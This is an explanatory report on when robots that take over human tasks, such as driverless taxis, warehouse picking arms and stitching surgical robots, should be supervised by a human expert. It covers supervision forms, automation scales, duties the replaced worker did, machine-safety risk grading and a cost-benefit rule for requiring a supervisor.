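# When a robot replaces a human at a task: when supervision by a human expert should be required

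## Robots that take over a person's task, and four ways to supervise them

A person supervises a robot when the robot carries out a task and the person keeps the power to approve its actions, advise it, stop it or take over. Engineers developed the idea largely for work in places that people could not safely reach, such as the sea floor. Robots now also do tasks that drivers, warehouse pickers and surgeons used to do, and the organisations that run them often keep a person on to watch or help. What that person can do and how long they have to do it vary greatly from one robot to the next, and both affect whether a law should require the person to be there.

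### What counts as replacement

In this report, a robot replaces a person when it carries out a task that a person did before and chooses its own movements while doing it. Human-factors researchers often define automation more broadly, as a machine's execution of a function that a human previously carried out. That definition includes a thermostat and a welding arm that repeats one programmed path, but neither counts as a replacement here. An engineer fixed the arm's movements beforehand and could inspect every one, which nobody can do for a machine that works out its movements during the task. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019), a short review, makes a similar distinction. It treats repetitive work in fixed, simple surroundings as a solved problem and says the difficulty starts where the robot has to adapt.

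This report returns to three examples. A driverless taxi chooses its speed, its lane and when to turn. A parcel-picking arm scans a bin of mixed packages, selects one and works out where to grip it. A surgical robot plans a row of stitches and places them itself. Each robot takes over a task rather than a whole job. Driving, for example, is only part of a taxi driver's work.

Each of the three has a counterpart that only assists. Lane-keeping software nudges the steering wheel, a warehouse cart brings the shelf to the picker, and a mechanical holder keeps the camera still for the surgeon. A quick test is whether the task stops when the machine is switched off. It does if the robot has replaced the worker, whereas an assisted worker can continue, though more slowly or with more physical strain.

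Remote control is different because a person still performs the task, however elaborate the machine. Sheridan (1989) described teleoperation as extending a person's sensing and handling, through a communication link, to artificial sensors and motors somewhere else. Many surgical robots work this way. The surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements. People commonly use "surgical robot" for both these machines and those that plan their own stitches, which causes a good deal of confusion about how much supervision "robotic surgery" needs.

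### Supervisory control

Control that falls between remote control and full independence is usually called supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, named it by analogy with a human supervisor who directs subordinates. In his strict definition, one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop.

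A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. The picking arm senses that a parcel is slipping, compares its grip with the grip it should have, tightens, and measures again, many times a second. Closing the loop means doing the correcting. A supervisor works outside this loop, in a slower cycle of five jobs listed by Sheridan. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, instructs it, watches it work, intervenes when something goes wrong or the task ends, and learns from the result. For a taxi fleet, planning might mean deciding which streets the cars may use, and learning might mean closing a junction to them after a week of problems there.

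In an experiment in Sheridan's laboratory in the late 1970s, an operator programmed the rules for removing a nut from a bolt, and a mechanical arm carried them out. The operator moved the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered a short program. The arm then grasped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the arm exceeded a set threshold, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm repeated these steps. Otherwise, the nut was free and a second program dropped it in a box. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or freeze the arm with a stop button.

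This arrangement suits slow or unreliable communication links. When the robot controls its own grip locally, a delay holds up the next instruction but does not disturb the grip. The drawback was recognized as early as 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter in a volume on human-factors research, observed that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility "and very little to do".

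### Four forms of supervision

"Supervision" is a broad term. The arrangements now in use can be sorted by who must act first and how long the person has to act.

Under **prior approval**, a person must approve the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The surgical robot scans the tissue, computes where each stitch should go and displays the plan, but it does not move the needle until the surgeon agrees. The surgeon can take as long as the patient can safely wait, which may be minutes during a routine closure. If a vessel opens, it may be only seconds, and then a robot that waits for approval adds to the danger.

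Under **continuous monitoring**, the robot acts first, and the person must notice unprompted that something is wrong and stop it. Safety monitors in driverless taxis do this work. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* mentions such monitors behind the wheel in Austin, Texas. The monitor has to react between the first visible sign of an error and the harm, while a car at 30 mph travels more than 13 metres every second.

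With **on-call assistance**, the robot works alone until its software detects a situation it cannot resolve and sends a request. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff answer specific requests but do not watch any car continuously, and that the car's software can use or reject their answers. How long the person has to answer depends on whether the robot can reach a safe stop, meaning a state it can get to by itself in which waiting does little harm. If nobody answers, a truck from the driverless-truck company Aurora is designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The weakness of on-call assistance is that the software sends no request about an error it does not recognise, so the person never hears about it.

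**Later review** happens after the robot has acted. A reviewer goes through the records of parcels that the arm crushed or put in the wrong chute, finds that most were soft bags, and changes the grip settings. The reviewer has perhaps a day to do this before the same error does harm again. Later review can't save the parcels already crushed, so it suits work in which the first error is tolerable.

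Operators mix these forms of supervision, sometimes within a single request. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that when its car meets an ambiguous scene, it stops and sends remote staff a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the agent may approve or replace. On-call assistance then becomes prior approval for one manoeuvre. May Mobility's staff likewise approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo's cars need no such permission. The company told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered, though it withheld the figures as confidential. Operators also use later review, which covers the supervisors too. Tesla audits a selection of remote sessions every week, and May Mobility records its agents' screens.

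### What a "level" of automation hides

Engineers more often use a scale than a list of forms. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms. The table below follows the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and the right-hand column adds the nearest of the four forms.

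| Level | What the computer does | Nearest form of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | None: the person does the task |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | None: the person does the task |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | None: the person does the task |
| 4 | Suggests one option | None: the person does the task |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Prior approval |
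| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Continuous monitoring, roughly |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Later review |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Later review, if the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | None the person can rely on |
| 10 | Decides and acts, and ignores the person | None |

The scale fits poorly in two places. At level 6, the machine announces each action and then pauses, but a moving car makes steering corrections much too fast to announce them. The scale also has no level for on-call assistance, because it describes how a computer handles one decision, and a robot that calls for help changes levels between decisions. Such a robot may run at level 7 or above for an hour, then drop to level 5 for a blocked street.

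Sheridan later said that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues corrected the largest fault in the levels by splitting a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action) and giving each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A robot can then have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another.

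The stitching robot finds the edges of the wound, computes the stitch positions and drives the needle by itself. It leaves only the third function, the decision, to the surgeon. With the surgeon's console robot, a person does the analysis, makes the decision and controls the movement. Calling both machines "semi-autonomous" would not tell the hospital what skills the surgeon needs. Approving a plan takes judgement about tissue and stitches, while working the console also takes trained hands. Parasuraman and colleagues make the wider point that automation changes human activity rather than simply supplanting it.

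Even four numbers leave out how hard the task is to judge. Li proposes a separate scale for supervised robots, on which the second and third steps both require continuous supervision and differ mainly in the task. Entry-level tasks follow simple rules, and the robot can measure the result itself; grasping an object is Li's example. Specialist tasks such as surgery take people years to learn, and even experts may disagree about whether an operation went well. Only at the fourth step does the robot work like a human expert and consult others when it needs to. Li argues this from definitions and reports no experiment, but the distinction has a practical use. An arm that can weigh what it is holding has a way to detect a failed grasp and call someone. A surgical robot with no agreed measure of a good result has much less to go on, which is a reason to doubt that on-call assistance alone would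 suit it. (Surgery has its own scale of autonomy levels.)

### Is a remote driver a supervisor?

Two robotaxi companies have practices close to the boundary between supervision and remote control. In February 2026 Markey asked several firms whether their remote staff ever drive the cars. Karen Steakley, Tesla's director of public policy, replied in a March 2026 letter that Tesla's staff do so as a last resort. She wrote that they normally give advice, change a waypoint or nudge the car a short distance. If those options run out, an operator may take direct control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access, and may then drive at up to 10 mph. This allows Tesla to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it on foot.

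Waymo answered no. Its staff may suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software is designed to reject an unsafe one. The company does have a tool for one rare situation, when a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could use it to prompt the car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until the car is out of the way. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

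In terms of the four functions, a Waymo agent who answers "yes, that road is closed" contributes to the analysis, and one who draws a path contributes to the decision. In both cases the car still carries out the action and can decline to. A Tesla operator at the controls, by contrast, has taken over the action as well. Interiano reports that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, made its own distinction in 2023. Under it, remote assistance supplies information or advice, and the automated system alone determines how to carry it out safely.

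The same difference matters when the connection fails. If the link drops while a Waymo agent is typing, the car's own software is still driving, but if it drops while a Tesla operator is steering, the software must take back the driving in the middle of a manoeuvre. Delay also matters when a remote operator is steering. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres. With that delay each way, a remotely steered car moving at 10 mph would travel about 1.3 metres between the camera capturing an image and the car receiving the operator's steering command in response, not counting the operator's reaction time.

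A remote Tesla operator is a supervisor until they take control of the car, and then a driver. The power to take over is part of supervision, but while the operator steers, the robot is no longer replacing a human, and anything that goes wrong is a human driving error. Electrek (2026) describes two such errors. In July 2025 a remote operator drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both speeds were within Tesla's cap, and in both cases a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. Tesla's report to the federal regulator on a third crash, in Houston, also listed a remote driver. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the blogger Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, later counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports.

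These cases show that taking over can cause harm, but not how often it does, because Tesla does not disclose how many times its operators take control. A few bumps would be a fair record over ten thousand rescues but not over fifty. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* reports that Markey called Tesla's refusal to disclose the number "especially concerning."

Waymo says its staff only advise the car, but they still bear some responsibility for what it does. The software can refuse a suggested path only if it detects the danger, and it often requests help because it could not interpret the scene, so it may well accept a wrong answer about a closed road. Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, expects people to keep a role in how the vehicles behave "and therefore a role to play in safety", as quoted in The News International's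 *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI*. Using Waymo's shoulder tool is even closer to driving, because it leaves the software almost no choice of movement. If agents began to use it regularly, the claim that they only advise would be hard to defend.

Both companies' arrangements would satisfy a rule that required only "a human who can intervene," but Tesla's needs someone who can drive safely using delayed video, and Waymo's needs someone who can tell from a few camera images whether a road is really closed.

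## What the replaced worker did besides the task

Most work includes duties that few employers would think to write into the job. A taxi driver can get out to move a traffic cone or shake a sleeping passenger awake. Remote staff can tell a stopped robot taxi that the road ahead is closed, but they can't do either of these things. A parcel picker who smells something leaking from a box sets the box aside. A surgeon closing a wound stops stitching if the tissue is the wrong colour. Workers also improvise when equipment breaks, help people nearby, and answer for the result. A robot that takes over the listed task does none of this unless its designers thought of it, so any duties they left out fall to somebody else or go undone.

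### Dividing work between people and machines

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a job should go to a machine and which to a person. The classic aid is a list in a 1951 report on air-traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It includes six things people did better than the machines of the day: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing much information for long periods and recalling the right part of it, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. It also includes five things machines did better: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

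Thirty years later, when the world had about 10,000 industrial robots, Parsons and Kearsley still called this division of labour the main human-factors issue in robotics (*Human Factors and Robotics*, 1981). They saw little chance that the work would be done entirely without people.

Parts of Fitts's list are out of date. Laser sensors work in the dark, so detecting faint light is no longer a clear human advantage. The human advantage in improvising has lasted better. Philip Koopman says in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) that people have "an amazing ability to muddle through a novel situation", and he thinks machine learning is at its worst there. More seriously, the list helps only with functions that somebody has already written down. A designer who starts with "steer", "brake" and "choose a lane" can assign each one sensibly and never think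 of "wake the passenger".

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized the whole method in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that a machine can't take over one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged, because the machine creates new work. Once an arm does the gripping, someone has to clean its suction cups, free it when it jams and find out why it has stopped. They made the same criticism of the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues, since choosing a level of automation for each function still treats functions as interchangeable parts. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines would work together.

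The disagreement is narrower than that paper's title suggests. Both sides accept that automation changes people's work, and a designer who fully agrees with Dekker and Woods must still decide who frees the jammed arm at 3 a.m. Their objection is a good reason to avoid settling that decision once and for all from a general list of strengths, and to review everyone's work after the robot arrives.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described what tends to happen when designers hold the common view that human operators are unreliable and should have less to do. The designers automate every task they can work out how to automate. The operators, though considered unreliable, are left with the tasks that the designers found too difficult. These tasks are an arbitrary mix that includes the hardest and rarest cases,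 and the operators get little practice at them.

The operators Bainbridge described were on duty to do the work that automation left over. A driverless taxi has no operator on board, so some of this work goes to remote staff, and any physical task goes to whoever is nearby.

### Robotaxis in the way of police and firefighters

Early on 1 March 2026, during the response to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi attempted a U-turn and stopped sideways in the road with an ambulance behind it. Axios reconstructed what happened next, partly from a bystander's video. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff, as the company's training guide instructs. He took about 30 seconds to get into the car and then nearly a minute, with Waymo on the line, to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking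 garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

During the response to a mass shooting in Austin, a driverless car's software failed to clear the road and its remote staff had no way to drive it, so a police officer spent about a minute and a half moving it. A human driver would have moved the car, or the officer could have shouted at the driver to do it. Making way for a siren and obeying a police officer are so much a part of driving that people rarely think of them as separate duties.

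According to The Austin Chronicle, Lieutenant William White told council members that Austin police had seen the cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023, obeying traffic signals more than the officers directing traffic. Waymo (2024), however, announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had confirmed that its cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Those tests took place on a closed course, and a car that understands one officer there may still fail in a crowded street. City staff also expected operators to set up a virtual boundary of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency to keep their cars out, but on 1 March that did not happen quickly or at the expected scale.

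The press has found other cases, though the counts are small and measure different things:

- Forbes obtained San Francisco Fire Department reports on more than 60 incidents since the start of 2023 involving Waymo or Cruise, then its rival. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* notes that some were fairly harmless.
- During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stayed where they were, although the company designs them to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo did not explain why, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). People had to move more than 60 of the cars, some of which were blocking responders, as Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports.
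- TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* identifies at least six cases in which first responders had to move a Waymo. In Redwood City, California, the highway patrol had turned everyone around, but the robotaxi could not turn. A Waymo employee wanted the officers to drive it away and find transport for the passenger.
- In late May 2026 a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building, according to local media cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

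In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, refused to call these scenes rare "edge cases". He classed the failure as a functional insufficiency, meaning roughly that the system lacks an ability it needs, even when nothing in it has broken. The letter gives no counts of these incidents. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) points out that a week later the agency had still not opened a formal investigation.

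Morrison also observed that human drivers who impede an emergency response face fines and even jail. When a car is empty, it isn't obvious who would face those penalties. Police had no driver to cite in the case that Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes, in which a Waymo tried to pass two police cars that were weaving across a California freeway to slow traffic for workers standing in the road ahead.

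None of these counts comes with a rate per mile or a figure for how often human drivers block ambulances. Some human drivers certainly do, which is why the fines exist. Waymo's own data also suggest that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. According to a CNN investigation summarised in SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), the cars may reduce many risks of human driving but often create new ones. So the incidents don't show whether robotaxis are safer overall. They are much better evidence that nobody was assigned one of the duties of the driver who was removed, and that the police and fire services took it on.

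A taxi driver can also shake a sleeping passenger awake. Waymo's remote staff talk through the speakers and look through the cabin camera, and if the passenger doesn't respond, company protocols often require them to call 911. Transport Topics reports that Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the remote agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. About 3% of calls about unresponsive passengers end with a trip to hospital.

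Remote staff have taken over other duties more successfully. Stumpf's *Don't Get Too Rowdy In A Waymo, Kids* describes how Waymo's staff saw two teenage riders shooting from a car in San Mateo, California, called the police, and told the teenagers that the car was having trouble so that they would stay inside. The weapon turned out to fire gel pellets. This duty suited a remote supervisor because it required only a camera, a telephone and calm judgment.

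Remote staff can't do the physical work, and cities have been paying for much of it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that local governments are "massively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated driving. He argued that the company loses much of its incentive to act when someone else is there to take responsibility. Landymore's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that responders are getting fed up with the role. California has since passed SB 1246, which will require operators to provide local support, according to Infobae. Texas will require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

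### Making an inventory of hidden duties

A designer can look for these duties before the worker leaves. Asking the worker helps, but the worker may not think of holding a door for a paramedic as work, so it helps to ask the people who relied on the worker too. For a taxi driver, these include paramedics, traffic police and hotel porters. Watching whole shifts, including a bad one, and reading old incident logs will reveal more.

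The list of duties should then state what triggers each one, how soon someone must act, and whether that person has to be on site. The on-site requirement immediately rules out many bad assignments. For example, a remote supervisor can notice that a car door is open but can't close it, so Waymo pays nearby gig workers to do that.

The designer can now give each duty to the robot, to a supervisor, to someone on site or to nobody. Giving a duty to a person works only if that person learns of the problem in time, has the means to act and has agreed to do so. The Austin officer had the means, because Waymo had put a code on the car and written a guide. According to GHSA, an American road-safety association, Waymo also offers responders a free online course on how to approach the car, get passengers out and disconnect the battery. But every new operator adds another procedure. Tom Dwiggins, the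 fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants one standard for all operators, because a crew with four minutes to respond has no time to look up whose car it is.

It can be sensible to assign some of the worker's other duties to nobody. Few robotaxi passengers will be harmed by having no driver to recommend a restaurant. But someone should make that choice deliberately and write it down, because otherwise others can't tell whether the duty was dropped on purpose or forgotten.

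Finally, the inventory should list who bears the cost of each assignment. When a passenger is asleep, the operator makes a telephone call and the city sends an emergency crew. If the operator counts only the call, it underestimates the total cost of remote supervision.

### A parcel cell at night

Suppose a picking arm in a fenced cell replaces the only picker on a warehouse's 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift. A supervisor in another city answers the arm's requests for help, and a security guard walks the building once an hour. The manager asks the picker, the guard and the day shift what the picker used to do besides picking, and makes this list.

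| Hidden duty | New owner | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside a leaking or smoking parcel | Robot stops the belt when a gas or heat sensor trips; guard deals with the parcel | Sensors, training for the guard, false alarms |
| Read a torn or handwritten label | Supervisor, from a camera image | A minute or so of the supervisor's time per parcel |
| Free a jammed belt | Technician on site | A night wage, or an idle cell until morning |
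| Hear that a bearing is failing | Robot, with a vibration sensor | The sensor, and other faults that it misses |
| Stop work because something looks odd | Nobody, unless the supervisor happens to be watching | Errors that repeat until someone reviews the records |
| Help a truck driver who falls on the loading dock | Guard | Up to an hour before anyone comes |
| Tell the day shift what went wrong | Supervisor, using the robot's log | Ten minutes a night |
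| Answer for missing or damaged parcels | A named shift manager | Time to check records of work the manager did not see |

The jammed belt is the easiest row to price. If a technician costs $40 an hour, five eight-hour nights cost $1,600 a week. If the belt jams twice a week and each jam delays $600 worth of deliveries, the technician saves at most $1,200 and is not worth hiring for one cell. With two such cells, the maximum saving rises to $2,400, so the technician can be worth hiring. These figures are invented, but a real warehouse could find its own in the maintenance log.

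That calculation leaves out the truck driver on the dock. The picker was always close enough to hear the driver call for help, at no extra cost, and the warehouse loses that safeguard when it replaces the picker. A technician hired to clear jams would restore it. An emergency button on the dock would also do so, for less money, if the driver can reach it.

Noticing when something looks odd is the hardest of the picker's duties to reassign. Parsons and Kearsley described interlocks that keep a conveyor from starting until the robot is in position, and similar devices can stop the belt for any condition an engineer foresaw. The human picker could also stop for something no one had foreseen. To keep that ability, the warehouse would need continuous monitoring or a person in the building with a reason to walk past the robot's cell.

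### The job that remains

By this point the technician has several duties that have little in common, much as Bainbridge predicted. *Advanced robotics and automation*, a policy brief from the European workplace-safety agency EU-OSHA, treats the work left to people as a direct result of how tasks are divided between people and robots, and its health effects as dependent on its design. The brief gives most weight to job control, a worker's say over decisions, timing and method. Very autonomous robots can reduce that control, and workers may come to feel that they are only supporting the robot's work.

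The agency warns in particular about tying a worker closely to a machine that sets the pace, which it links to emotional exhaustion, irritability, poorer mental health and lower job satisfaction. Highly autonomous robots may also make workers feel less responsible for the task, which is a problem if the employer relies on them to step in. Having fewer colleagues may mean less social support, though the agency notes that researchers have not yet studied this much. It also says that robots can take over heavy and dangerous work, and that a good division of tasks can reduce errors and raise motivation. Its main guideline is to keep the human in control.

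Only part of the evidence behind this advice comes from research on robots that choose their own movements. The brief cites a 1987 study of manufacturing technology for the close tie between worker and machine. Rosen, Heinold and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced robotics and automation*, a longer report for the same agency, searched four databases for work connecting robots with outcomes such as job control, isolation and wellbeing. Four of the 42 results added relevant information, and the team found another 72 publications by other means. The general findings about job control are well established, but applying them to a technician beside a picking arm takes some extrapolation.

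Even so, the warehouse can have its technician wait beside the cell and clear a jam whenever a light flashes, or it can let the technician plan the night's maintenance, decide when the arm should handle difficult packages, and stop the belt without asking anyone. The second job needs more training and probably better pay, but it puts someone near the cell who has the authority to act when a parcel starts to smoke.

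## How to measure the stakes, and when they justify a supervisor

The usual argument for having an expert supervise a robot has three premises:

1. The robot will sometimes make a seriously harmful error.
2. An expert would notice the error and correct it in time.
3. The harm averted is greater than the costs of supervision, including any harm the supervisor does by mistake.

According to the argument, supervision should be compulsory if all three premises are true. People often rely on the first premise alone. Li writes that supervision becomes more intense as operations become more dangerous, and treats expert opinion as the gold standard. This fairly describes what organisations do, but danger alone doesn't show that a supervisor would help. The harm may come too quickly for anyone to prevent, or the supervisor may be the one who is wrong.

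In Austin in January 2026, a remote supervisor gave a Waymo robotaxi the wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, the car had stopped for a school bus and sent a query to remote staff about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash.

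There was good reason to want a human to check how Waymo's robotaxis responded to school buses, although on this occasion the check made things worse. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had issued a recall the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

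### What makes the stakes high

Severity is the most obvious component of the stakes. It runs from a crushed parcel to a death.

Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate question from how much it costs. A pallet of ruined televisions costs more than a small scar, but an insurer can replace the televisions. A mistake can also become harder to reverse with time. A surgeon can easily remove a badly placed stitch while the wound is open, but a week later the same correction may take a second operation.

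The number of people exposed includes everyone an error could hurt, both the first time and when it recurs. Unlike one driver's fatigue, a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, so a fleet can repeat an error on many streets before anyone has reviewed the first case.

The stakes depend partly on whether the people at risk have consented. A patient can refuse robotic surgery and a passenger can refuse a driverless taxi, but a child crossing the taxi's path has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the trip. The same injury is no worse medically for the child than for the passenger, but imposing the risk on the child is harder to justify.

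The stakes are the harm an error would cause, however likely the error is. A given error has the same stakes whether a robot makes it once in a million operations or once in a hundred. Someone who lowers their estimate of the stakes because errors are rare, and then multiplies it by the error rate, counts the rarity twice.

Time to harm, the interval between the first visible sign of an error and the damage, should also be measured separately because it determines whether a supervisor can intervene in time. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph (about 7.6 metres per second) braked and hit a student who was on foot. The student reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb. The stakes for the student were very high, but the remote agent took both actions after the collision.

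### How machine-safety engineers grade a risk

Engineers have a standard way to combine some of these quantities. ISO 13849-1 is an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, such as the interlock that stops a robot arm when someone opens the gate of its cell. It includes a risk graph, a small decision tree with three branchings. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, explains how a designer works through it:

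- **Severity** is either slight, meaning a normally reversible injury, or serious, meaning a normally irreversible injury or death.
- **Exposure** is frequent if people reach into the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Otherwise it is seldom or short.
- **Avoidance** is either possible under specific conditions or scarcely possible.

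The answers lead to a required performance level, which is the reliability the safety function must have, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest).

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Going from slight to serious injury raises the requirement by two letters, while greater exposure or a lower chance of avoiding harm each raises it by one. Irreversibility therefore counts most, which seems right.

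For example, a technician might enter a parcel cell twice a week to free a jam. The arm could fracture the technician's skull, so the injury is serious, but exposure is infrequent. If the arm moves too fast to dodge, the interlock needs level *d*. If the motors are too weak to move the arm faster than a slow walk, and there is room to step back, level *c* is enough. The designer may count only physical limits of this kind, because a software speed limit could fail along with the rest of the control software.

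A newer edition of the standard gives more guidance on whether a person can avoid harm. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists five factors. Any one of three can justify rating avoidance "scarcely possible": the danger develops too fast, there is no room to get away, or people can't perceive it. The other two, the user's skill and the complexity of the operation, count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. The standard is about the person in danger, but a supervisor faces much the same obstacles. Even a highly skilled expert can't stop an error that is over in a tenth of a second or doesn't show on the camera.

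The risk graph determines how reliable a technical safeguard must be, but not whether a human supervisor is needed. It also has no branch for consent or for how many people one accident could injure. Engineers who follow the standard first look for a design that can't cause the harm, then add safeguards. They rely on information and organisational measures alone only in exceptional cases, when technical protection isn't economically reasonable. A human supervisor is closest to an organisational measure, so before hiring someone to watch a dangerous arm, the warehouse should find out whether a weaker arm or a better fence would be enough.

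### The decision rule

Suppose the engineers have done that and some risk remains. Whether a supervisor is worth having then depends on what the supervisor would catch, what they would spoil and what they would cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, made a similar comparison to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They weighed the misses and false alarms of each against the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones and the prior probability of a failure. The same ingredients work for a robot that already does the task and may or may not need a person added. Six quantities are needed:

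- *p* is the robot's harmful error rate, per task.
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the supervisor notices and corrects in time.
- *L* is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- *f* is the rate of wrongful intervention, the share of correctly performed tasks that the supervisor makes worse.
- *M* is the loss from a wrongful intervention.
- *c* is the cost of supervising one task.

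In a fraction *p* of tasks the robot errs, and the supervisor saves *L* in a fraction *d* of those. The average saving per task is p·d·L. In the remaining 1 − p the robot is right, and the supervisor loses *M* in a fraction *f* of them. The operator pays *c* every time. Supervision is worthwhile when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Moving the terms that contain *p* to the left and dividing gives the break-even error rate:

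p = (f·M + c) / (d·L + f·M)

If the robot makes harmful errors more often than this, supervision prevents more loss than it causes.

Here is an example with invented figures. The supervisor catches 60% of harmful errors, each of which would cost $1 million. The supervisor also spoils 1% of correct tasks, at $10,000 each, and costs $20 per task. The top of the fraction is $100 + $20 = $120. The bottom is $600,000 + $100 = $600,100. The break-even rate is about 1 error in 5,000 tasks. Changing one figure at a time gives:

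| Change | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 |
| An error costs $10 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| The supervisor catches only 10% of errors | 1 in 830 |
| The supervisor works for nothing | 1 in 6,000 |
| The supervisor never intervenes wrongly | 1 in 30,000 |
| A wrongful intervention costs $1 million | 1 in 61 |

The second row fits the common view that higher stakes call for supervision. When the loss is ten times as large, supervision is worth its cost even if the robot errs a tenth as often. In the third row, the robot does better alone, even though it makes a million-dollar error once in every 1,000 tasks. The supervisor catches only 10% of those errors, which averts an average of $100 of loss per task, but costs $120 per task.

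If the catch rate *d* is zero, supervision is never justified, however high the stakes, because the rule multiplies the loss *L* by *d*. The second premise of the argument therefore can't be taken for granted. The catch rate needs to be measured, since it may be well below what an employer would guess.

In the example, wrongful interventions cost five times as much as the supervisor's time, though they happen in only one task in a hundred. They can also be serious. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One described a company that let people abort an operation to increase trust in the system, although an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at higher risk. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) advises designers against having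 people supervise every task, because robots do some tasks better without help.

*M* needs to be measured with care because it depends on what the robot would have done alone. At the Austin school bus, the car had stopped and was uncertain. The agent's answer caused the illegal pass if the car would otherwise have waited for the bus to leave, but it changed little if the car would have driven on after a minute without an answer.

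The six quantities also affect one another. A robot that rarely errs gives its supervisor little practice and little reason to stay alert, so *d* may fall as *p* falls. *Designing automation for human use* (2010) treats automation's effects on people, including complacency and loss of skill, as the primary criteria for deciding how much to automate, and reliability and the risks of an action as secondary. For the rule, this means finding out *d* and *f* for the actual arrangement before relying on *L*.

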